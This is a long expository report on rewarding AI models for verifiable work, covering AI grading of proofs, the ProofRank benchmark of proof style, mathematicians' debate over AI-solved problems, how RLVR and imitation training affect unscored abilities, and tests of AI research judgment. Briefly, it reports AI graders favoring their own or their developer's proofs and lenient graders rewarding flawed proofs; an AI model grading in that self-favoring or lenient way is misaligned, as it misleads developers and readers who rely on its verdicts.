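Both answers and steps improved. Qwen3-8B already answered nearly everything correctly, so its answer score rose by only about 2 points, while the share of fully verified steps rose by 32 points. Someone who looked only at the answers would have missed most of the effect. For the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the step checks improved answers more than they did for Qwen3-8B, but four out of five steps still failed.

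Some of the improvement carried over to puzzles from another collection, FOLIO, which use kinds of rules absent from training. Right answers rose from 88.9% with the untrained model to 90.9% with the trained one, and fully verified steps rose from 38.9% to 59.7%.

No people judged these proofs. The step scores use the same kinds of check as the reward, so they could overstate the improvement a reader would notice. The method also requires the puzzle's premises in formal logic. Most mathematical writing has no formal version, and producing one is hard, so developers who want to reward ordinary proofs generally need an AI model to grade them.

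### How well AI models grade proofs

Early attempts to have models grade proofs went badly. Petrov and colleagues had three models grade the USAMO proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the human judges had given them 0.9. The more accurate o4-mini still favored proofs by OpenAI's models.

Newer graders came much closer to matching experts on contest problems. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other. If the human judges err 5% of the time, even a perfect grader would agree with them on only about 95% of proofs. Graders were usually less accurate on their own proofs. For example, o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs and at least 85% of those by each of the other models.

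An automatic grader that ranks models well can still misjudge individual proofs. The average scores that Luong and colleagues' grader gave models correlated with experts' averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted individual proofs into four classes, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or marking scheme. The most accurate model classified only 54% correctly. A grader that scores every model too generously can also correlate highly with experts.

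Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) found in *QEDBench* that AI models graded university-level proofs generously. They had five models write proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them. Seven AI models then graded the same proofs. The table shows three of these AI graders. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs it passed | Valid proofs it failed |
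|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is closest to the experts', partly because its errors cancel out. It wrongly passed 12.8% of all proofs and wrongly failed 8.3%, so it misjudged about a fifth of them.

Such a grader can score models too high and still understate their improvement, because its errors shrink measured gains, as they did on GenEval. If DeepSeek-V3's error rates stayed the same, a real gain of 10 points would raise its score by less than 5.

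The error rates vary, however. Graders tended to be too lenient in combinatorics and too strict in complex analysis, where experts accept steps that are standard in the field. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme barely changed its agreement with the experts.

Lenient grading is especially harmful when it determines the training reward on hard problems. Suppose a model's proofs of a difficult theorem are valid 10% of the time, and a grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates decides which to reward. Out of every 100 attempts, it would reward about 9 valid proofs and 34 flawed ones, so nearly four-fifths of the rewarded proofs would be flawed.

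A marking scheme written for the particular problem helps a model grade proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared model grades with expert scores out of 7 on 435 proofs. Without a marking scheme or a reference solution, o3 scored the proofs 0.92 points too high on average. With both, the average bias almost disappeared, though individual scores were still off by nearly a point. The best grader combined several runs that used both. When it chose the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 when experts chose and 2.48 when a simple pass-or-fail grader did.

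Those aids require a known solution, which an open problem doesn't have. Tests of graders on research-level proofs are also still small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test of 16 proofs, three of them correct, from the referees' reports on First Proof's second round.

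## Correct proofs and proofs that mathematicians value

Valid proofs of the same theorem can teach a reader very different things. For example, the rule that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ follows quickly from the identity $n^2-(n-1)^2=2n-1$, but this proof doesn't show how anyone would think of the identity. Another proof is to write the sum twice, once forwards and once backwards. Each of the $n$ columns then adds up to $2n$, so the two copies together make $2n^2$. The same method works for any evenly spaced numbers. A third proof uses a square grid of dots. Enlarging the grid from $n-1$ dots a side to $n$ takes one new row and one new column that share a corner, which is $2n-1$ dots. A child can follow this proof, though it helps less with other sums.

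A checker that tests only validity gives all three full marks. Readers may also want a proof to be short, to need little calculation, to use ideas they already know, or to give them an insight they can use elsewhere. Some want to see several approaches to the same problem.

### How ProofRank compares correct proofs

In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) built ProofRank, a benchmark to measure some of these qualities automatically. Models write full solutions to 382 competition problems with known final answers. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that each answer is right and that the argument has no gaps. These checks gave the right verdict on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions. ProofRank compares the quality of two models' solutions to a problem only if both models solved it.

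| Measure | What ProofRank looks at | Who might want the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | How much of the text a model can cut without changing the argument | A student who needs every step spelled out |
| Computational ease | Which of two proofs relies less on heavy calculation | Someone who wants a mechanical argument that skips nothing |
| Cognitive simplicity | Which of two proofs is easier to follow | A reader looking for unusual ideas |
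| Diversity | How varied a model's techniques are over four attempts | A user who wants consistent answers |
| Adaptivity | Whether a model can solve the problem with a technique it is told to use | Nobody |

To measure conciseness, GPT-OSS-120B shortens each proof as much as it can while keeping the argument the same. The *compressibility ratio* is

$$
C=\frac{\text{words in the original proof}}{\text{words in the shortened proof}} .
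$$

Suppose two proofs of the same problem have 300 and 240 words, and can be shortened to 200 and 80. Their ratios of original to shortened length are 1.5 and 3. ProofRank rates the 300-word proof as more concise because only a third of it is padding, compared with two-thirds of the other. Ratios within 10% of each other count as a tie. Because the ratio measures wasted words rather than reading time, a proof that takes a needlessly long route can still do well if it wastes no words.

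GPT-OSS-120B judges computational ease and cognitive simplicity by reading two proofs and picking one. For diversity, it groups each model's correct proofs by technique, and ProofRank calculates the entropy of the groups. For four proofs, entropy is 0 if all use the same technique, 0.56 if only three do, and 1.39 if all four use different techniques.

ProofRank turns the wins and losses on each measure into ratings with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Each model $m$ gets a strength $\beta_m$, and the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

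$$
P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_a-\beta_b+\gamma)}} ,
$$

where $\gamma$ corrects for the judge's tendency to favor whichever proof comes first. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, counting a tie as half a win, and the published rating is $400\beta+1200$. A 100-point lead on this scale means winning about 56% of comparisons, which is less than on the usual Elo scale.

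Comparing proofs problem by problem avoids a bias in average scores. A weak model mostly solves easy problems, which tend to have short, simple proofs, so its average would make it look better than it is.

### Accuracy and proof style

Petrov and colleagues rated 13 models released up to August 2026. The table shows eight of them in order of accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's solution passed the correctness filter.

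| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 463 | 852 | 1096 | 1227 | 1314 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
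| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 850 | 829 | 1182 | 1132 | 1139 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.9% | 1144 | 988 | 1266 | 1311 | 1049 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differed most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, because it restated the goal, explained each step at length and repeated the result at the end. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average was 1.4 times, and its rating implies that it would win about 99% of comparisons with Gemini on conciseness. On cognitive simplicity, the best of the 13 models would beat the worst only 65% of the time.

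Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.89 with adaptivity. Much of this correlation comes from the scoring, which counts an attempt to use a requested technique only if the solution is correct. Accuracy's correlations with the other four measures were only between 0.2 and 0.4. Yet on every measure except diversity, the highest-rated model was one of the three most accurate.

Both results can be true because the rank correlation covers all 13 models, and the other ten nearly cancel out the effect of the top three. Among those ten, the published ratings give rank correlations with accuracy of about −0.3 for conciseness and −0.6 for both computational ease and cognitive simplicity. The two Gemini models are fourth and fifth for accuracy but the least concise of the 13, while Qwen3.5, the least accurate, ranks fourth for computational ease. The top three also do not rank high on every quality.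 GPT-5.4 is seventh for conciseness, and GPT-5.6 Sol is tenth for diversity.

With only thirteen models, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The results do show that a very accurate model can also write compact proofs without heavy calculation. They also show that a developer can't assume these qualities will come with accuracy.

The comparison had to be restricted to correct proofs. When Petrov and colleagues included wrong solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's conciseness rating fell by 375 points, while the rating of Step 3.5 Flash, which solved only 34% of the problems, rose by 303. Many of Step's wrong solutions were simple, high-level arguments that didn't work. A training reward for simple proofs would therefore need to depend on correctness, just as a reward for tidy code has to depend on passing the tests.

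The models also tended to use different techniques from people. About 24% of their correct solutions took an approach not found in the human solutions the researchers had collected, and 31% of the human solutions took an approach not found in the models' solutions. In geometry, models often used coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers. The collection of human solutions is incomplete, so a technique missing from it isn't necessarily new.

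### The cost of asking for shorter proofs

The ratings show what models do without instructions about style. Petrov and colleagues then asked 11 of the models to change one quality at a time.

| Request | Median change in the matching rating | Median change in accuracy, in points | Largest fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be brief (mild) | +634 | −5.5 | 15.6 |
| Be brief (strong) | +1,114 | −10.9 | 31.7 |
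| Use less computation | +250 | −2.3 | 13.4 |
| Use more computation | −181 | +0.5 | 13.4 |
| Write an easier proof | +66 | −1.8 | 14.7 |
| Write a harder proof | −262 | −1.1 | 11.8 |

Nearly every model could change its style on request, but models that tried to be brief skipped important steps or stated them without proof, so their solutions no longer passed the completeness check. The mild request achieved more than half of the strong request's effect with half the loss of completeness.

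Some of this loss is unavoidable because a proof has to contain its essential steps. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most accuracy under the strong request, falling from 93% to about 62%. Its compressibility ratio was already down to 1.46, so only about a third of its words could be cut.

But several results suggest that much of the loss came from how the researchers asked. Under the mild request, GPT-5.4 gained 1,170 points of conciseness and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest drop in each of the last four rows of the table, losing between 12 and 15 points whether it was asked for more computation or less, or for a harder proof or an easier one. If opposite requests do similar damage, the extra instruction itself is probably the cause, rather than a conflict between style and correctness.

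ProofRank's measurements of conciseness are also evidence against a strict trade-off. GPT-OSS-120B cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's finished proofs to less than a third of their length on average, and according to another automatic check, 94% of its rewrites of all models' proofs kept the argument fully intact. Finding a proof first and shortening it afterwards might avoid most of the loss. Researchers could test this by comparing the completeness of shortened proofs with that of proofs that were brief from the start. They could also add a neutral instruction of similar length to see how much any extra request lowers accuracy.

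### How well the measures match readers' judgments

ProofRank's measures are themselves automatic proxies, and a language model does most of the scoring. To check them, three of the researchers and one outside annotator with olympiad experience compared pairs of solutions, making 112 judgments on each quality. Agreement between two people counted as 0% if they picked opposite proofs and 50% if only one had a preference. Random choices would therefore give about 50% agreement.

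People agreed with each other 85% of the time on computational ease and 81% on cognitive simplicity, and GPT-OSS-120B's judgments matched the researchers' about as often. People agreed only 58% of the time on conciseness. The annotators found that solutions were wordy in different ways, and each noticed different padding. The compressibility ratio matched their judgments 60% of the time and a word count only 42%, so the ratio is the better measure, but people's judgments are too inconsistent to confirm that it reflects what readers mean by concise.

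The annotators also judged which proof was more insightful, meaning it offered ideas a reader could use elsewhere. They agreed with one another 85% of the time, as often as on any other quality. ProofRank doesn't rate insight, and the closest link the researchers report is a weak correlation of 0.28 with cognitive simplicity. A model could therefore improve on all five measures without giving readers more insight. The agreement figures are uncertain because the outside annotator judged only 22 pairs for each quality.

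In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), Collins and colleagues asked people how helpful they found a model's mathematics. Models were far weaker then. According to Petrov and colleagues' summary, correctness and perceived helpfulness were correlated but could diverge substantially. A reader may find an answer helpful despite an algebra error if it names the theorem they were looking for, or get little from a correct answer that only repeats what they already knew.

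Even a careful rating of helpfulness would depend on who gives it. Petrov and colleagues suggest running the same comparisons separately with groups such as school students, teachers and research mathematicians, because a step that is obvious to one group may be the main difficulty for another.

### Understanding as the goal of mathematics

Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, point out that experienced readers judge a proof partly by its "smell", an impression they form before checking the details. In a good proof, they can see which part is difficult, which parts are routine and why the strategy succeeds. This makes the proof more convincing, because a reader who knows the strategy can often repair a small mistake. It also helps readers see where else the method might work.

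Formal checking tests only whether a proof is correct. Klowden and Tao warn that an AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which look well written and pass every check but teach the reader little. They cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which contained redundant and inexplicable steps even though software had verified them. They also expect that motivation and insight will be harder to improve by reinforcement learning, because software can't easily score them and published papers rarely record the failed attempts that led to a proof.

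ProofRank doesn't really test this prediction, which is about a certain kind of training. The strong results of the most accurate models are mildly encouraging, but their developers trained them on much more than formal correctness, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a proof includes an explanation of its strategy.

Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It appeared on September 11, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They object that AI companies have turned problem solving into a benchmark, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

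The argument is that when a person solved a famous problem, the solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying them, until a student could learn them from a textbook. According to the declaration, AI companies often announce solutions in a rush, without time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. Few people will ever understand the ideas unless mathematicians take them up and develop them. Working on problems also trains students, and that benefit disappears if a machine supplies the result.

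A valid proof is now weaker evidence of new human understanding than it was when only people could write one. This resembles benchmark drift, except that the checker makes no mistakes.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) he objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand, while others, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also didn't sign, is a clear example of the second group. He most loves solving hard problems before anyone else does, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

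Gowers does accept that people learn from working on problems, even when they fail to solve them. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are always 6. He found that for $n$th powers, every number in the $n$th row of gaps is $n!$. This didn't prove the theorem, but he understood the subject much better when he later met it in class.

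In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the most direct case against the declaration. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that mathematicians have always understood selectively. They routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and the proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. On this view, formally verified machine proofs are more results to build on. Nguyen compares the loss of old problem-solving skills to the arrival of satellite navigation, which he says nobody regrets.

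Nguyen's argument works well for people who need a theorem only as a tool, since they just need to know that it is true. It is weaker as a reply to the point about training. Sailors wanted to know their position, which they can get from satellites, but a student works on a problem to become better at mathematics, and receiving the answer doesn't make them better.

Other replies put more of the responsibility on mathematicians. In the same collection from Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan notes that universities and journals spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they published, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, argues that proving theorems was always an incomplete stand-in for what mathematicians value. A computer could list theorems forever by applying the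 rules of logic to the standard axioms, and nobody would call that success. He also thinks the basic problem is the technology itself, so better behavior by AI companies wouldn't solve it.

If solved problems no longer show that people understand more, mathematicians need something else to reward. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could have thought of an idea. A proof usually begins with definitions, whereas a motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves. It may also begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong. Of the three proofs about odd numbers, the one with the grid of dots is closest to a motivated explanation, because a reader can see where $2n-1$ comes from.

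Sanderson, who makes popular videos explaining mathematics, acknowledges that the proposal favors his own kind of work and that software will never verify an explanation the way Lean verifies a proof. But he thinks people can judge explanations fairly consistently by asking, for each new idea, whether it is clear where the idea came from. The high agreement on insight among ProofRank's annotators gives this some support, though they compared short competition solutions, not research.

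Litt warns against rewarding exposition or theory-building simply because AI is still worse at them, since AI is improving faster than universities can change their rules. He argues that even a machine that wrote beautiful explanations of everything it proved would not by itself produce human understanding, so mathematicians would still have work. In *Math 2.0*, a lecture given a month after the declaration, Tao (2026) also describes a future in which AI tools help sustain the mathematical community.

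## Effects on abilities that no checker scored

People use the same model to solve equations, write emails and answer questions about a document. Training that rewards only mathematics or code changes the whole model, so it can also change abilities that the reward didn't measure.

A growing gap between two abilities is not evidence that either one got worse. Suppose training raises a model's score on checkable tasks from 40 to 70, while its writing score starts at 50 and ends at 40, 50 or 60. The checkable score rises relative to the writing score in all three cases, by 40, 30 or 20 points. The model has *lost* some writing ability only in the first case. In the other two, its writing ability is *lagging*, because it has stayed flat or risen more slowly. Someone who mainly wants help with writing would be better off keeping the old model in the first case, but would lose nothing by switching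 in the other two.

### Training one model on mathematics in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects. The base model had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions.

Two copies learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. One copy imitated solutions written in the larger model's "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and the other imitated solutions written without that mode. A third copy learned by RLVR, using GRPO with 16 attempts per problem, a reward for the right final answer and no KL penalty.

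| Test | What it covers | Original model | Imitation, with thinking | Imitation, without thinking | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Telling facts from invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
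| CoQA | Conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |

The RLVR model scored higher than the original on all 12 tests in the study, including five not shown here. The model that imitated long reasoning got almost as good at contest mathematics but did worse than the original on seven of the 12. By these scores, the imitation model lost much of its ability to follow instructions, while the RLVR model's ability stayed about the same, since its rise of 0.8 points on IFEval is too small to count as an improvement.

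Some of the other changes may come from the form of the answers. On HaluEval, a model has to tell factual content from invented content, so random guessing should be right about half the time. A score of 2.3% probably means that the model rarely gave its verdict in a form the scoring program accepted, not that it forgot what is true. The original model's 10% on CoQA is also suspiciously low, since the model is given the passage that the questions are about. Part of the later gain may come from learning to give answers that the program can match.

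### The transferability index

Huan and colleagues sorted the 12 tests into three groups of four: mathematics, other reasoning (programming, science, planning and medical exams), and tasks that need little reasoning, which are the last four in the table. For each group $g$, they averaged the relative change in score:

$$
D_g=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(\frac{y_i}{x_i}-1\right) ,
$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the model's scores on the group's $i$-th test before and after training. The *transferability index* compares this change with the change in mathematics:

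$$
\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{D_g}{D_{\text{math}}} .
$$

A positive index means the other group improved along with mathematics, and a negative one means it got worse. The RLVR model's scores rose by an average of 176% in mathematics and 52% on the low-reasoning tasks, which gives an index of 29.

That number depends heavily on one test, CoQA, because relative gains give great weight to tests with low starting scores. The CoQA score nearly tripled from 10 points, which accounts for 88% of the gain on the low-reasoning tasks. Without CoQA, the index would be below 5.

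Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also make the smaller loss look like the larger one. The model that imitated long reasoning lost an average of 65% on the low-reasoning tasks and has an index of −41. The model that imitated solutions without long reasoning lost 45%, but its index is −250 only because its mathematics barely improved. The sign of the index is informative, but its size is a poor measure of how much a model gained or lost.

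Huan and colleagues also evaluated more than 20 reasoning models, most of them already released. In their detailed comparison, all nine models trained by imitation had negative indices for the low-reasoning tasks, ranging from −3 to −166. Five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had positive indices, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −7. However, eight of the nine models trained by imitation improved on other reasoning tasks.

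The models' starting points favor reinforcement learning in this comparison. Seven of the nine imitation models started from versions that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they had more ability to lose than the six reinforcement learning models, which all started from base versions and had more room to improve. The fairest comparison is between two versions of General-Reasoner built on the same base model. Their indices for low-reasoning tasks were −57 with imitation and +39 with reinforcement learning, which supports the main finding.

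### Why imitation did more damage

In RLVR, a model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly makes some of what it already writes more likely. This fits Yang's finding that RLVR-trained models mainly got better at using steps their starting versions could already produce. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate another model's text, including its habits.

A model that has learned to second-guess itself on olympiad problems may do the same when someone only wants an email. Huan and colleagues asked trained models to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, then checked which words and symbols the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 for the RLVR model, including "formally" and the brackets, and 158 for an imitation model, including many repetitions of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively".

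The RLVR model also stayed closer to the original overall, even though its training had no KL penalty. On IFEval's prompts, its KL divergence from the original was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the model that imitated solutions without long reasoning.

Another measurement fits the explanation less well, because the size of the shift in a model's internal activity doesn't predict the damage on low-reasoning tasks. Huan and colleagues summarized each model's internal activity by its two main directions of variation and measured how far the average moved during training. On these tasks it moved by 37 for the RLVR model and 38 for the model that imitated long reasoning, yet the RLVR model improved while the imitating model lost more than any other.

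Besides the source of the text, the two methods differed in learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. It was 50 times higher in the imitation runs, and an imitation run with a lower rate might have done less harm. The experiment is good evidence that this RLVR recipe was safer than these imitation recipes, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

Software scored all of these tests, so they also measure checkable components, though not the ones in the reward. IFEval can check whether the email's title is in double angle brackets, but not whether the email is tactful. None of the tests covers creative writing. IFEval, HaluEval and CoQA also used only one answer per question, so they couldn't show whether the model's answers had become more alike. Pictures did become more alike when Liu and colleagues trained an image model on PickScore. The tests could also have missed a loss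 of style.

### Reliability and professional work in released models

Released models give some idea of whether unscored abilities have declined as mathematics and programming improved. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Astra also seems to make fewer unsupported claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, then changed them to 2% and 9.4% later that day, and OpenAI kept revising the metric afterwards. Either pair shows a large improvement, but the revisions make its exact size doubtful. OpenAI also changed much else between the two models, so the improvement can't be credited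 to training on mathematics.

The same model did worse on the professional tasks in GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark adapted from OpenAI's GDPval and run by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models. Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points below Sol's, which on the usual scale means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between them. But Astra scored higher than Sol on a test of business workflows (69% to 60%) and on a test of reasoning about professional documents (31% to 27%).

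Astra may have stopped too early rather than lost an ability. At its highest effort setting, it took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. A thinner report leaves the user worse off either way, but the cause matters to a developer because a model that stops too early may only need different instructions.

Evidence on creative work is more impressionistic. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, describes asking it for something that would impress readers. On the first attempt it produced a video with a twist ending, which Mollick thought was close to what a human expert could do. He also thinks AI's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. One person's reaction to one video is weak evidence about the average quality of a model's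 creative work, and weaker still about how RLVR affected that quality.

### Judging research proposals

Software can't check which of two research ideas is more worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers reported strong confidence.

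The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' choice in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick it in 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The test has too few pairs to establish that even Fable 5 did better than guessing. A score of 60% means about 55 right answers, and a model that guessed would average 46 and get at least 55 about 4% of the time. If 20 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one did this well would be about one half. The same proposal can also appear in up to ten pairs, so the 92 pairs contain less information than 92 separate pairs would.

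The shortfall against people is much clearer than the differences between models. Fable 5's 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If two models' errors are unrelated, their scores have to differ by about 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The lower scores of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore aren't good evidence that their judgment is worse than Fable 5's.

Models can also score poorly because they consistently apply the wrong standard. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 got 69% right.

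The human standard is also uncertain. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised it to 68%, and requiring a large difference in scores raised it to 77% on the final pairs. The test therefore covers cases where people were unusually likely to agree. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but covers only 50 of the pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimates that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objects that the models were also too limited, since they wrote few tokens and couldn't search the web.

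*TASTE* measures how well a model judges research, so it doesn't directly test transfer, which concerns how people judge the model's own work. A model might choose badly between proposals and still write good ones, or the reverse. The result still matters for training because developers often use a model as the judge when they want to reward work that software can't check, and a judge that is close to guessing would provide almost no useful signal.

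An early-stage project, *TastyBench*, avoids human labels by asking models to predict which papers will gain citations faster. Leading models were also bad at this. But the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed proxy for good research, so a model that learned to predict them might not get better at choosing projects.

### The claim of a growing gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, believe that AI is improving faster on tasks whose success is easy to verify than on open-ended ones, and call the difference a "growing chasm". They made the claim while announcing STABL, a new research organization that plans to study AI progress and its effects on society. In support, they cite a study that all three helped write, about whether AI agents can do AI research.

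*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on one research question from each of two teams whose papers were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate funds for computing. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed its paper.

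The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the writing dense, and the conclusions unsupported. Originality scored highest, at 3 and 2 out of 4.

The agents' records show where the research went wrong. The agents proposed promising directions, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They also had AI reviewers criticize their drafts. Those reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and didn't use the criticism to plan better research.

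Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the original agent software caused them. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the findings tentative and acknowledges that its authors are known for a particular position in this debate. They recruited collaborators with other views, some of whom disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea.

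Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, although the papers fell well short of the standard. The contrast between engineering and research judgment is more convincing because it appeared within the same projects. But the agents all date from about the same time, so these results show a gap without showing whether it is growing, which would take measurements from at least two times.

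Some earlier evidence suggests that AI systems can produce acceptable research. Kirgis and colleagues note that one of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 passed the review threshold for a conference workshop in 2025. They give such results little weight, because reviewing is noisy and developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

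### Evidence from professional work

In GDPval, where professionals judged complete deliverables, Patwardhan and colleagues found that the leading models were improving roughly linearly over time. Ratings of professional work shouldn't improve much if open-ended ability is stuck, so this is evidence that it is improving. Abilities that software can check may have improved faster over the same period, however, so the gap between them and open-ended ability may still have grown.

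Later evidence comes from Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tested AI on tasks from his job, and it failed them all. By October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on a scoring guide for a different set of tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the 11 tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and the overall verdict on whether AI could do the organization's work was "not yet".

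The two attempts used different tasks and scoring, so going from complete failure to 65% isn't a measured gain. Work can also earn a partial score of 65% when nobody would accept it as finished. OpenAI promised "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra and five other models on Epoch AI's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee.

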